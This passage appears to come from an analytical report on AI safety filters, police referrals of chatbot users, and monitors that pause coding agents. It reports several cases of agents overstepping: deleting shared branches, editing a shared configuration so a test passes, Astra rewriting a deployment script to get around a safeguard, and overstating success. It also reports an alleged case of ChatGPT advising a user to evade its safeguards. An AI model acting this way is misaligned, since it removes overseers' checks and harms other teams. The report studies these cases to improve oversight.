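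A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but cause more misses. If it catches 80 of the 100 dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the harmless ones, or about 1,000, then 7.4 percent of flags are right. Compared with the lower cut-off, 9,000 fewer people are wrongly flagged, but 15 more dangerous conversations get through. That is 600 fewer false alarms for each additional miss, so the lower cut-off is better only if one miss is worse than 600 false alarms. Many people would accept that judgment for a filter against biological weapons that merely switches users to a weaker model, but few would accept it for a filter against rude language that suspends accounts.

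These sums assume that everybody agrees on which 100 conversations are dangerous. For many policies they don't. Consider 1,000 flags from a filter against hacking:

- 300 are clear requests to break into someone else's system.
- 300 ask for a working exploit without saying whose system it is for.
- 400 are ordinary debugging.

A reviewer who reads the policy as forbidding any exploit unless the user has shown permission will judge 600 of the 1,000 flags correct, while one who reads it as forbidding only evident attacks will judge 300 correct. The difference comes from how they read the policy, since both reviewed the same flags with care.

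A filter can also seem to improve when only its reviewers' standards have changed. If a company's reviewers apply the policy leniently in spring and strictly in autumn, the share of flags they judge correct could double with no change to the software. To rule this out, the company could mix flags from the old and new versions and give them to the same reviewers without saying which is which.

### What a majority vote hides

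When people label the examples, a developer commonly asks a few people about each example and keeps the majority's answer. With a small panel, that answer depends heavily on who happens to be asked. If 40 percent of people would call a message harmful, a randomly chosen panel of three will have a majority for "harmful" about 35 percent of the time. The developer then trains the classifier on that label as though people agreed on it.

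Aroyo and colleagues built the *DICES Dataset* (2023) to preserve this disagreement. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In the other, 60 to 70 people from the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations. With 123 raters, the message in the example would get a majority for "harmful" only about 1 percent of the time. A large panel makes the label depend much less on which raters are chosen, but 40 percent of people still object to the message, and a majority label treats their ratings as mistakes.

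The labellers who object to a message may also have something in common. Suppose 20 of 100 labellers belong to a group that a message insults. Eighteen of them call it harmful, as do 24 of the other 80. Only 42 of the 100 call it harmful, so the majority label is "harmless", although 90 percent of the labellers in the insulted group disagree.

*Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, proposes making the choice of labellers explicit. Their system learns to predict how each individual labeller would judge a new text. The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six belong to the insulted group, and the system predicts its verdict. In the example, about 5.4 of the six jurors from the insulted group and 1.8 of the other six are expected to call the message harmful, for a total of 7.2 out of twelve, which changes the label. When practitioners chose their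 own juries in a trial, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found similar divisions over images. Rastogi and colleagues had a large and demographically varied set of people rate the output of image generators for 1,000 prompts, and groups differed significantly in what they considered harmful. Disagreement also makes classifiers harder to evaluate. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) tested how well programs could sort chatbots' refusals by type. The researchers' own classifier matched the majority of human labellers 52.47 percent of the time, and the best language model 52.10 percent. Sorting into many types is harder than answering yes or no, so these scores are better than they look. Some answers counted as errors may also have been given by a sizeable minority of the labellers.

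A jury makes most sense for questions like whether a message is insulting, where the reaction of the people concerned is itself evidence. It would be a poor way to judge a laboratory procedure, because most people can't tell whether it would work. Experts can, but their labels will still depend on whether they think amateurs mainly lack hands-on skill or good advice. Recording that assumption with each label would help.

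Generating examples from a constitution avoids the vote. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter that anyone can download, learned from about 1.26 million such examples, of which about 35 percent are harmful, 48 percent are harmless but close to the boundary, and 17 percent are ordinary harmless requests. The data pairs harmful prompts with similar harmless ones to teach the classifier where the boundary lies, which should reduce wrongful refusals of questions that only sound dangerous. But a prompt that two biologists would argue over still gets one definite label or is left out. The few people who write the constitution and the model that interprets it decide such cases without resolving the disagreement. Still, if the company publishes the constitution, critics can challenge its rules more easily than the votes of thousands of anonymous labellers.

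A developer could also train on the proportion of people who object, labelling the message in the earlier example 0.4 instead of 0. Contested texts would then tend to get middling scores, and the system could send those to a reviewer. Cunningham and colleagues tried graded labels for their probe and found that they worked about as well as yes-or-no ones. But their grades came from another classifier's confidence, so the result doesn't show how well grades that reflect disagreement among people would work.

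### Borderline work and vetted access

Sometimes the text of a request doesn't show whether its purpose is legitimate. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, may type exactly what a criminal would. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Relabelling can't help a classifier distinguish between two people who send the same words, so developers have begun to check who is asking.

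Whether a filter should block a request can depend on who sends it. Suppose allowing a harmful request is 200 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so that the filter should block a request when the chance of harm is above about 0.5 percent. It should then block requests for an exploit from anonymous users if 2 percent of those who ask intend an attack, but allow the same requests from vetted professionals if only 0.02 percent do.

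When Anthropic first described such a scheme in October 2024, it planned to judge partners by their "overall trustworthiness" and by how beneficial their work was. Both of those are open to dispute. By October 2026 it had turned much of this into a list of documents, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out for three levels of access:

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
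|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

Individuals show government ID. A testing firm applying for Red Team access can submit proof such as a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability or an accreditation from an industry body. A firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic can check most of this far more reliably than it can judge intent from a message. But the documents show that an applicant is established and competent, not that it is harmless, and the requirements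 favour firms that already have a reputation. A talented researcher working alone can't apply for the level that allows exploit writing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

OpenAI loosens its filters for some users and tightens them for others. After the first small group of testers, it planned to open Astra's advanced security abilities to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It makes the model refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Before the launch, the company said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, including for defenders.

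Biologists have waited longer than security professionals. In June 2026, Anthropic said some researchers would be able to use its strongest model for biology within weeks. In August, Fable 5 was still redirecting professional biology and drug-development requests. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme it runs with the US government, and by November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. In the meantime, most of them had to use the company's weaker Opus models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to keeping its weapons filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users. The policy includes no matching commitment on how many legitimate requests the filters may block, or for how long.

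Applicants whom Anthropic rejects for the security programme can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and Anthropic decides again. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block work that an approved user's access level allows. Users can report blocks they think are wrong, which helps the company refine the filter, but someone responding to a cyberattack needs the answer before the company can do that.

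## When a flagged user is reported to the police

A wrong flag usually means that a harmless user is refused an answer or, at worst, loses an account. When the flag concerns a threat of violence, a mistake can also send the police to an innocent person's home, and a missed threat can lead to deaths. Developers therefore use an escalation ladder, in which software finds the conversation and people decide how far to escalate it.

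### From flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the ladder for ChatGPT:

| Step | Question at this step | What happens if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Does this activity show signs of a possible violation or harm? | A trained reviewer reads it in context |
| Human review | Did the user break the rules, or might they carry out an act of violence? | OpenAI bans the user, passes the case up, or both |
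| Deeper investigation | How serious is the risk of real-world harm? | Staff consider a referral, with expert help in difficult cases |
| Referral | Is there an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others"? | OpenAI notifies the police |

OpenAI's own logs show what a user has already done, which is the basis for a ban, but a referral to the police depends on what the user is going to do. Someone who spends an evening asking for gory shooting scenes may break the rules without being a danger to anybody. Someone who calmly mentions once that he has bought a gun and knows when his ex-wife leaves work may have barely broken a rule.

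A reviewer has to believe that the user is serious and able to act before calling a risk "credible", and that the harm could happen soon before calling it "imminent". A chat is poor evidence for either judgment. It may contain a name, a weapon or a theme the user returns to every night, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether there is a gun in the house, or whether the user is drunk, joking or writing a novel.

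*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises press reports of two cases in which Anthropic reported a user to the police. In August 2026, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him. Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her after Anthropic reported the messages, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports, though he doesn't think it should have kept quiet in either case.

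OpenAI publishes its condition for reporting users to the police, and has loosened it. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* said the company "may" refer cases involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By April 2026, OpenAI had changed "threat" to "risk", dropped "serious physical", and said that it does notify the police when the condition is met. It added that a user need not have discussed the target, means or timing of an attack. A reviewer would normally look for those details to decide whether violence was imminent, so a case can now count as "imminent" on much less evidence than the word suggests. The change followed a case in which OpenAI had decided not to call the police.

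### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw them as warning signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

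On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Five were pupils at the local secondary school. The attack wounded at least 25 others, and police found her dead at the scene, apparently from a self-inflicted injury. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. The earlier ban became public later that month. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company then confirmed it had considered a referral and found that the account did not meet its threshold.

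OpenAI has described that threshold in two ways. A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The second test is harder to meet, because a person can be dangerous without having planned anything in a chat. If some of the dozen employees applied the first test and others the second, they could have agreed about what the messages said and still disagreed about calling the police.

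The managers' decision is defensible on the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who concluded in June that no shooting was about to happen may well have been right. That is a problem for the rule, since staff could have applied it correctly and still failed to report someone who went on to commit mass murder.

### What people learned only afterwards

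The reviewers in June 2025 did not have much of the evidence that now makes the case look obvious. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, and had joined online discussions of gun enthusiasts' videos. Neither activity would appear in a ChatGPT log. OpenAI's system for catching banned users had also missed her second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after her name became public.

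In September 2026 Mother Jones published an account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which Follman (2026) retold for Canadian readers in November in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relates the account's most disturbing claims, that the chatbot vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Mother Jones article does not disclose its sources. Joveski's (2026) *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* describes a later media report alleging that ChatGPT also gave her advice on weapons accessories in the months before the attack.

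If these accounts are accurate, they are serious evidence against the chatbot's own safeguards. They are weaker evidence about the decision in June, because nobody could then have read what she typed later. They also count against relying on a ban alone. OpenAI thought her dangerous enough to remove, but the ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not tell the police about the messages until after the attack.

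The most important thing hindsight adds is that anyone who reads the June messages now knows about the shooting. The reviewers had to pick her out from other users who had also described gun violence, and because attacks are so rare, nearly all of those users would never shoot anyone.

### New criteria and a proposed law

O'Leary also wrote that, under its newer criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. The newer criteria still include the words "imminent" and "credible", so OpenAI would now apply the same words to the same chats and reach the opposite decision.

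She said OpenAI had worked on the criteria "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Global News asked when the changes had taken effect and reported no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI changed its criteria before February, it already held the record of a banned user who met them. Applying the new criteria to old cases might have brought that user's messages to the attention of the police in time. In March, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for this kind of review of every message the company had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

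It is uncertain whether Canadian law obliged OpenAI to report her. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) notes that the company faces lawsuits over its silence, for which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. In June 2026, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require companies to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police when users pose a risk to others. The bill would also require crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Requiring companies to report their criteria would let outsiders criticise a high threshold, but would not in itself lower it. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

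The bill had not become law by late September, when the Mother Jones article renewed the pressure. Prime Minister Mark Carney then said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another one (Karadeglija 2026: *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

### A father's photographs of his sick child

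An older case, which was a false alarm, began in February 2021, when a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem. A nurse then asked the parents to send pictures before a video appointment. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), which calls the father Mark, reports that his phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software for finding new images of child abuse flagged them. A human moderator would then have checked them. Google locked his account and, as US law requires when a company finds such material, reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

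Mark lost his email, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. His phone service was also with Google, so he lost his number and could no longer get the security codes for his other accounts. The police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred", but couldn't tell Mark because his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December.

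Mark then appealed to Google again with the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures, and a later search of his account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video, but thought it was probably a family moment he had filmed one morning. A father in Houston had a similar experience that week. A detective cleared him quickly after seeing his messages to the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either.

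Human review did not prevent these mistakes. The moderators could see what was in the photographs, but they also needed to know who had taken them and why. When Google's staff looked further into Mark's account, they found another private scene and misinterpreted that too. Google had to classify an existing image, whereas a company reviewing a violent chat has to predict whether the user will attack someone. If trained reviewers can misclassify an image, there is little reason to expect them to do better at predicting an attack.

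### Should the bar be lower?

The best argument for a lower bar is that the police can find out things a chatbot company can't, such as whether someone owns a gun, whether neighbours have complained, and how the person behaves when an officer visits. Doubt about a case is therefore a reason to refer it. Sean Fraser, Canada's justice minister, told reporters that better assessment of credibility and imminence could prevent tragedies, according to The Logic. The harms are also unequal, and most people would accept many needless police visits to prevent one school shooting.

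The number of needless police visits worth accepting depends partly on what the visits achieve. If failing to prevent an attack is 999 times as bad as a needless referral, and a referral always prevents the attack, weighing the two harms favours calling the police whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.1 percent. If a referral prevents only one attack in ten, the threshold rises to about 1 percent. Nobody knows whether a call in June 2025 would have stopped a shooting the following February. The police might have found a reason to act, or they might have spoken to the teenager and taken no further action.

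Opponents of a lower bar worry first about the users who are reported. According to The Standard, OpenAI originally limited referrals to imminent risks on the grounds that broader alerts could cause unintended harm. Mark's case is an example of such harm, even though the police behaved reasonably. Wider reporting also means that strangers read more chats, which can be more intimate than anything people post on social media. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", but she could support a narrowly drafted duty to report deep concerns about safety. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would rather make companies disclose more about how they handle such cases.

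A lower threshold for reporting could also backfire. People who confide violent thoughts to a chatbot may be looking for help, and if they expect a visit from the police they may stop confiding. Then nobody can dissuade them from violence, and the reviewers lose the warning sign. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument in 2025, when it said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. But the same user may be both suicidal and violent. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described users' fury on learning that OpenAI might report them. The argument depends on users becoming more guarded, and their fury doesn't show that many did.

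The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Tumbler Ridge is mainly an argument against reading "imminent" strictly, since someone can be a credible danger for months. Mark's case mainly concerns what happens after a referral. He would have suffered far less if Google had kept his account intact while the police investigated, and restored it when they cleared him. Reducing the harm of false alarms in this way would also make a lower threshold for reporting users easier to justify.

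A company can also take a milder step than calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. A mistaken pause does little damage. But a pause won't stop someone already determined to attack, and alerting parents helps only if the user has a parent who will act.

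### What the published figures leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It announced the number on 30 October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The total therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI refers more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge, or how often its referrals are mistaken.

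OpenAI's other published figures measure different things. Some count emergency requests, in which governments approach the company for user data. OpenAI received 10 in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 28 for the first half of 2026, along with 126,597 child-safety reports, about 700 a day.

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about disrupting violence. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators had less context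 than OpenAI's reviewers.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by country. Even a full count would need follow-up to be useful. In 2021, the national centre that received Google's reports announced that it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, a count that included the sons of the two fathers.

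## Monitors that pause an AI agent

A monitor has a record of every command the agent ran and every file it changed, so it has better evidence than a reviewer who has to guess from a violent chat what a person will do. The remaining dispute is usually over whether anyone had allowed the agent to do those things.

Some monitors compare the agent's behaviour with a statistical profile of normal activity. If agents at a company usually change between three and ten files per task, such a monitor will flag one that changes 400. Engineers can build the profile from past sessions without deciding what agents ought to do, but the monitor then flags whatever is unusual. The agent that changed 400 files may have been renaming a product at the user's request. And if an agent has copied customer records to an outside server every night for months, the copying is part of the profile and the monitor won't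 flag it, even if nobody approved it.

Other monitors compare the agent's behaviour with what the user authorised. That is closer to what people care about, but requests are short and leave a lot unsaid. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer, and the log of commands can't show which they meant.

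### A failing test and a shared file

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a failing test. The test fails because a reply takes three seconds and a configuration file, which four other services also use, allows only two. The agent raises the limit to ten seconds, and the test passes.

A statistical monitor would flag the edit if agents at the company rarely touch configuration files, and ignore it if they often do. Neither result depends on what this programmer wanted. A monitor that tests for authorisation has to choose between two reasonable readings of the request. The programmer may have wanted the test to pass by any sensible means, or may have wanted a repair to the code under test, with everyone else's settings left alone. Several facts bear on the choice:

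| Fact | Suggests the edit was within the task | Suggests it was not |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmer said | "Check the settings too" | "Only change the payment code" |
| Why the test failed | The two-second limit was a mistake | The limit was right and the code is too slow |
| Who relies on the file | Only other tests | Services that customers are using |
| Who may change it | The programmer | Another team |
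| When the edit takes effect | After a colleague has reviewed it | Immediately |
| What stood in the way | Nothing | A refusal that the agent worked around |

If the edit is to a draft that a colleague will review, most programmers would probably consider it part of the job. If it changes another team's live services, the agent should have asked first, even though the command may be identical. Much of this information is not in the request, and some of it, such as an understanding between two teams, may not be written down anywhere.

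### Astra's monitor

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks and released it with a monitor that checks whether the agent's actions are authorised. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor examines the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the rest of the conversation for signs that the agent is acting outside "the user's intended instructions". Examples include transferring sensitive data without permission and making destructive changes nobody requested. The word "intended" means the monitor must infer what the user meant as well as process what they typed.

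The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially serious problem. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users may be asked to review the action before the agent continues. When another company's software runs Astra through the programming interface (API), the task stops instead. For some API requests, the system can only send an alert.

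OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that a flag means the agent's actions need review but doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions. The guide tells whoever is responsible for the task to compare the agent's actions with the intended work and to check for changes already made. The agent may have finished an action before the monitor flagged it, and stopping the task doesn't undo it. The alert may give no reason, for example when OpenAI has agreed not to retain the customer's data, so whoever decides whether the agent overstepped may have to start from their own records.

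OpenAI warned before the launch that the safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Long tasks are more likely to be stopped wrongly because they contain more actions. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful stop is 0.2 percent for a task with 20 actions and 39 percent for a task with 5,000.

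The system card's description of the monitor gives no rate of wrongful stops. The nearest figures come from a simulation. OpenAI had its models redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model imitating the tools, and the monitor graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73.

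Astra also received level 1 or 2 flags on 13.62 percent of the tasks, for lesser faults such as overstating its success. A system that paused at level 3 would have interrupted 34 tasks, and one that paused at any fault would have interrupted about 7,400. So the number of interruptions depends heavily on which actions a reasonable user would "strongly" object to.

One level 3 case shows how hard that can be. A user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. Arguably, the user had asked for this, since the request couldn't be carried out with the safeguard in place. But the user may not have known about the safeguard, or may not have had the right to waive it. The monitor's flag is defensible, but it depends on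 the judgment that permission for a result doesn't include permission to remove whatever prevents it.

### Claude Code's classifier

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting called auto mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier that checks actions before they happen. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable check, called Auto-review, for certain commands.

| | Astra's production monitor | Claude Code's auto mode |
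|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Conversation, actions and the agent's reasoning | Mainly the user's messages and the agent's actions |
| Timing | Alongside the agent's work | Before each action it checks |
| After a flag | Pauses or ends the conversation | Blocks the action and lets the agent try another way |
| When a person steps in | After a pause, in some products | After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session |

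Anthropic's instructions to the classifier settle many doubtful cases in advance. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Asking "Can we fix this?" does not authorise a repair. The default rules also block changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create.

But the classifier does not check the agent's edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse those edits later. In the failing-test example, the edit would go through if the shared file were in the project folder, but the classifier would probably block it if the file were elsewhere. A file's location is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to who depends on the file.

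Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the verdict. It originally also withheld the contents of files the agent had read, mainly to keep out hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier can lack a fact that would decide the case, such as a note at the top of the configuration file telling people to ask before changing it. After Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with simulated attacks, Anthropic's main change was to give it some facts about the setting, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12 to 7 percent.

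In its first published tests, the classifier worked in two stages, like Anthropic's newer content filter. The slower second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. It also raised misses from 6.6 to 17 percent on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be between about 9 and 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would overwrite shared work, but mistakenly treated a vague request or an earlier approval of something similar as consent. Better detection of dangerous commands would not have helped in those cases, because the disagreement was over what the user had permitted.

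A count of blocked actions is weak evidence of how well such a system works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But at the earlier rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 ordinary actions would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. Readers can't tell useful interventions from false alarms without knowing how long the sessions were and whether someone judged the blocks correct.

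### What constant alarms do to people

Anthropic introduced auto mode because users had largely stopped reading the requests for approval. By August 2026 they were accepting 97 percent of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of them. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

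The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, who might do better than the 13.6 percent figure suggests. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The experiment used plainly dangerous commands, so it does not show whether people or classifiers are better at judging borderline ones. These limitations do not easily explain the decline over a session, which resembles what hospitals call alarm fatigue.

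In a study led by Barbara Drew, a nursing researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), monitors for 461 patients in 77 intensive-care beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms in a month. Many were silent text messages, but Drew reports in *Staggering Number of Hospital Monitors Leads to Alarm Fatigue* that staff still heard 187 alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Her team checked nearly 13,000 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88 percent were false. UCSF (2014) lists missed life-threatening heart rhythms among the consequences of alarm fatigue.

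In one survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that nurses silenced, ignored or were slow to answer 61 percent of alarms before they received a manual on handling them, and 53 percent afterwards. Nurses still responded poorly to more than half of the alarms, which suggests that hospitals gain more by removing bad alarms than by telling staff to pay attention.

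What counts as a bad alarm is open to interpretation. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 15.3 percent of alarms were false and another in which only 16.9 percent had gone off for a proper reason. Differences between hospitals may explain part of the gap, but definitions matter too. A monitor may correctly report a drop in oxygen that resolves in seconds, but a nurse who runs to the bed has still made an unnecessary trip. Similarly, a monitor may pause an agent that did exceed its instructions, but in a way the user doesn't mind. A developer that counts such pauses as correct will report fewer false alarms than its users would.

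The hospital figures apply more directly to frequent approval requests than to a monitor that rarely interrupts, because someone who sees one pause a month has little chance to become numb to it. But a rare pause can be harder to assess than a hospital alarm. A nurse can look at the patient, while a user who returns to an agent after six hours may have to reconstruct hundreds of steps before deciding whether the last one was acceptable.

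### Who should resolve a pause

The user is the obvious person to ask, because the dispute is usually about what the user meant. In the failing-test example, the programmer could answer in seconds. But the programmer can't give permission for the four teams whose services use the file, and may click "continue" just to get back to work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of requests to approve a single action. Users must have rejected some plans over style or method, but the difference suggests that people think harder when they can see what an action is for.

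Anthropic's classifier should never allow certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This makes an accidental approval much less likely, though it doesn't stop a determined user.

A developer's own staff are better placed to resolve a pause when the agent works inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for training and testing under which the safety, security and research teams are paged when there is a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, so the agent doesn't keep working during a long argument. OpenAI estimates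 that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

The same arrangement would work less well for customers. OpenAI's staff don't know what a bank's programmers have agreed among themselves, and finding out would mean reading the bank's private work. They could still usefully handle cases where the user may be the problem or where the agent seems to be attacking someone else's computers, since a customer's permission wouldn't settle those cases.

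When nobody can resolve a pause, the task ends, as it does when the monitor stops a conversation through the API. Claude Code also shuts down after repeated blocks if no user is present. This is a sensible default when the agent may be about to do serious damage and no informed person is available, but stopping can also cause harm. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, and the customer then has to repair the result without the agent. Companies that run agents unattended should therefore name someone in advance who knows the task and has authority over the systems it touches, and should design long tasks so that they can stop safely between steps.

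## Who sets the criteria and who decides

Who decides matters more for a capability threshold than for a monitor that pauses a coding agent, because a wrong pause mostly affects one customer, while a wrong call on a threshold can affect people who have never used the model. Most legal systems divide this kind of authority into three powers. A legislature defines burglary, a jury decides whether the defendant committed it, and a governor may pardon him. For a capability threshold, the three powers are writing the trigger condition, deciding whether a model meets it, and waiving or changing the response.

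Someone who holds one of these powers can undo much of what the others do. A board may write a strict threshold, but the executive who applies it can interpret it narrowly. An executive who can waive the response can skip it even when the threshold is met. Rewriting the policy before a release has the same effect as a waiver. Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy, including the key commitments.

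### How three companies divide the powers

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the condition | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |
| Finding that a model meets it | Staff experts assess; chief executive and officer decide | Safety Advisory Group assesses; leadership decides | Not stated |
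| Waiving or changing the response | Chief executive and officer; also board and Trust if the case leans heavily on competitors | Leadership; board can reverse | An "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic says the officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Interpreting a threshold can have the same effect as rewriting it. When readers found two meanings in the sentence about compressing two years of progress into one, Anthropic amended the text, and amendments go to the board. The result for the next model would have been the same if the officer had announced which reading was correct.

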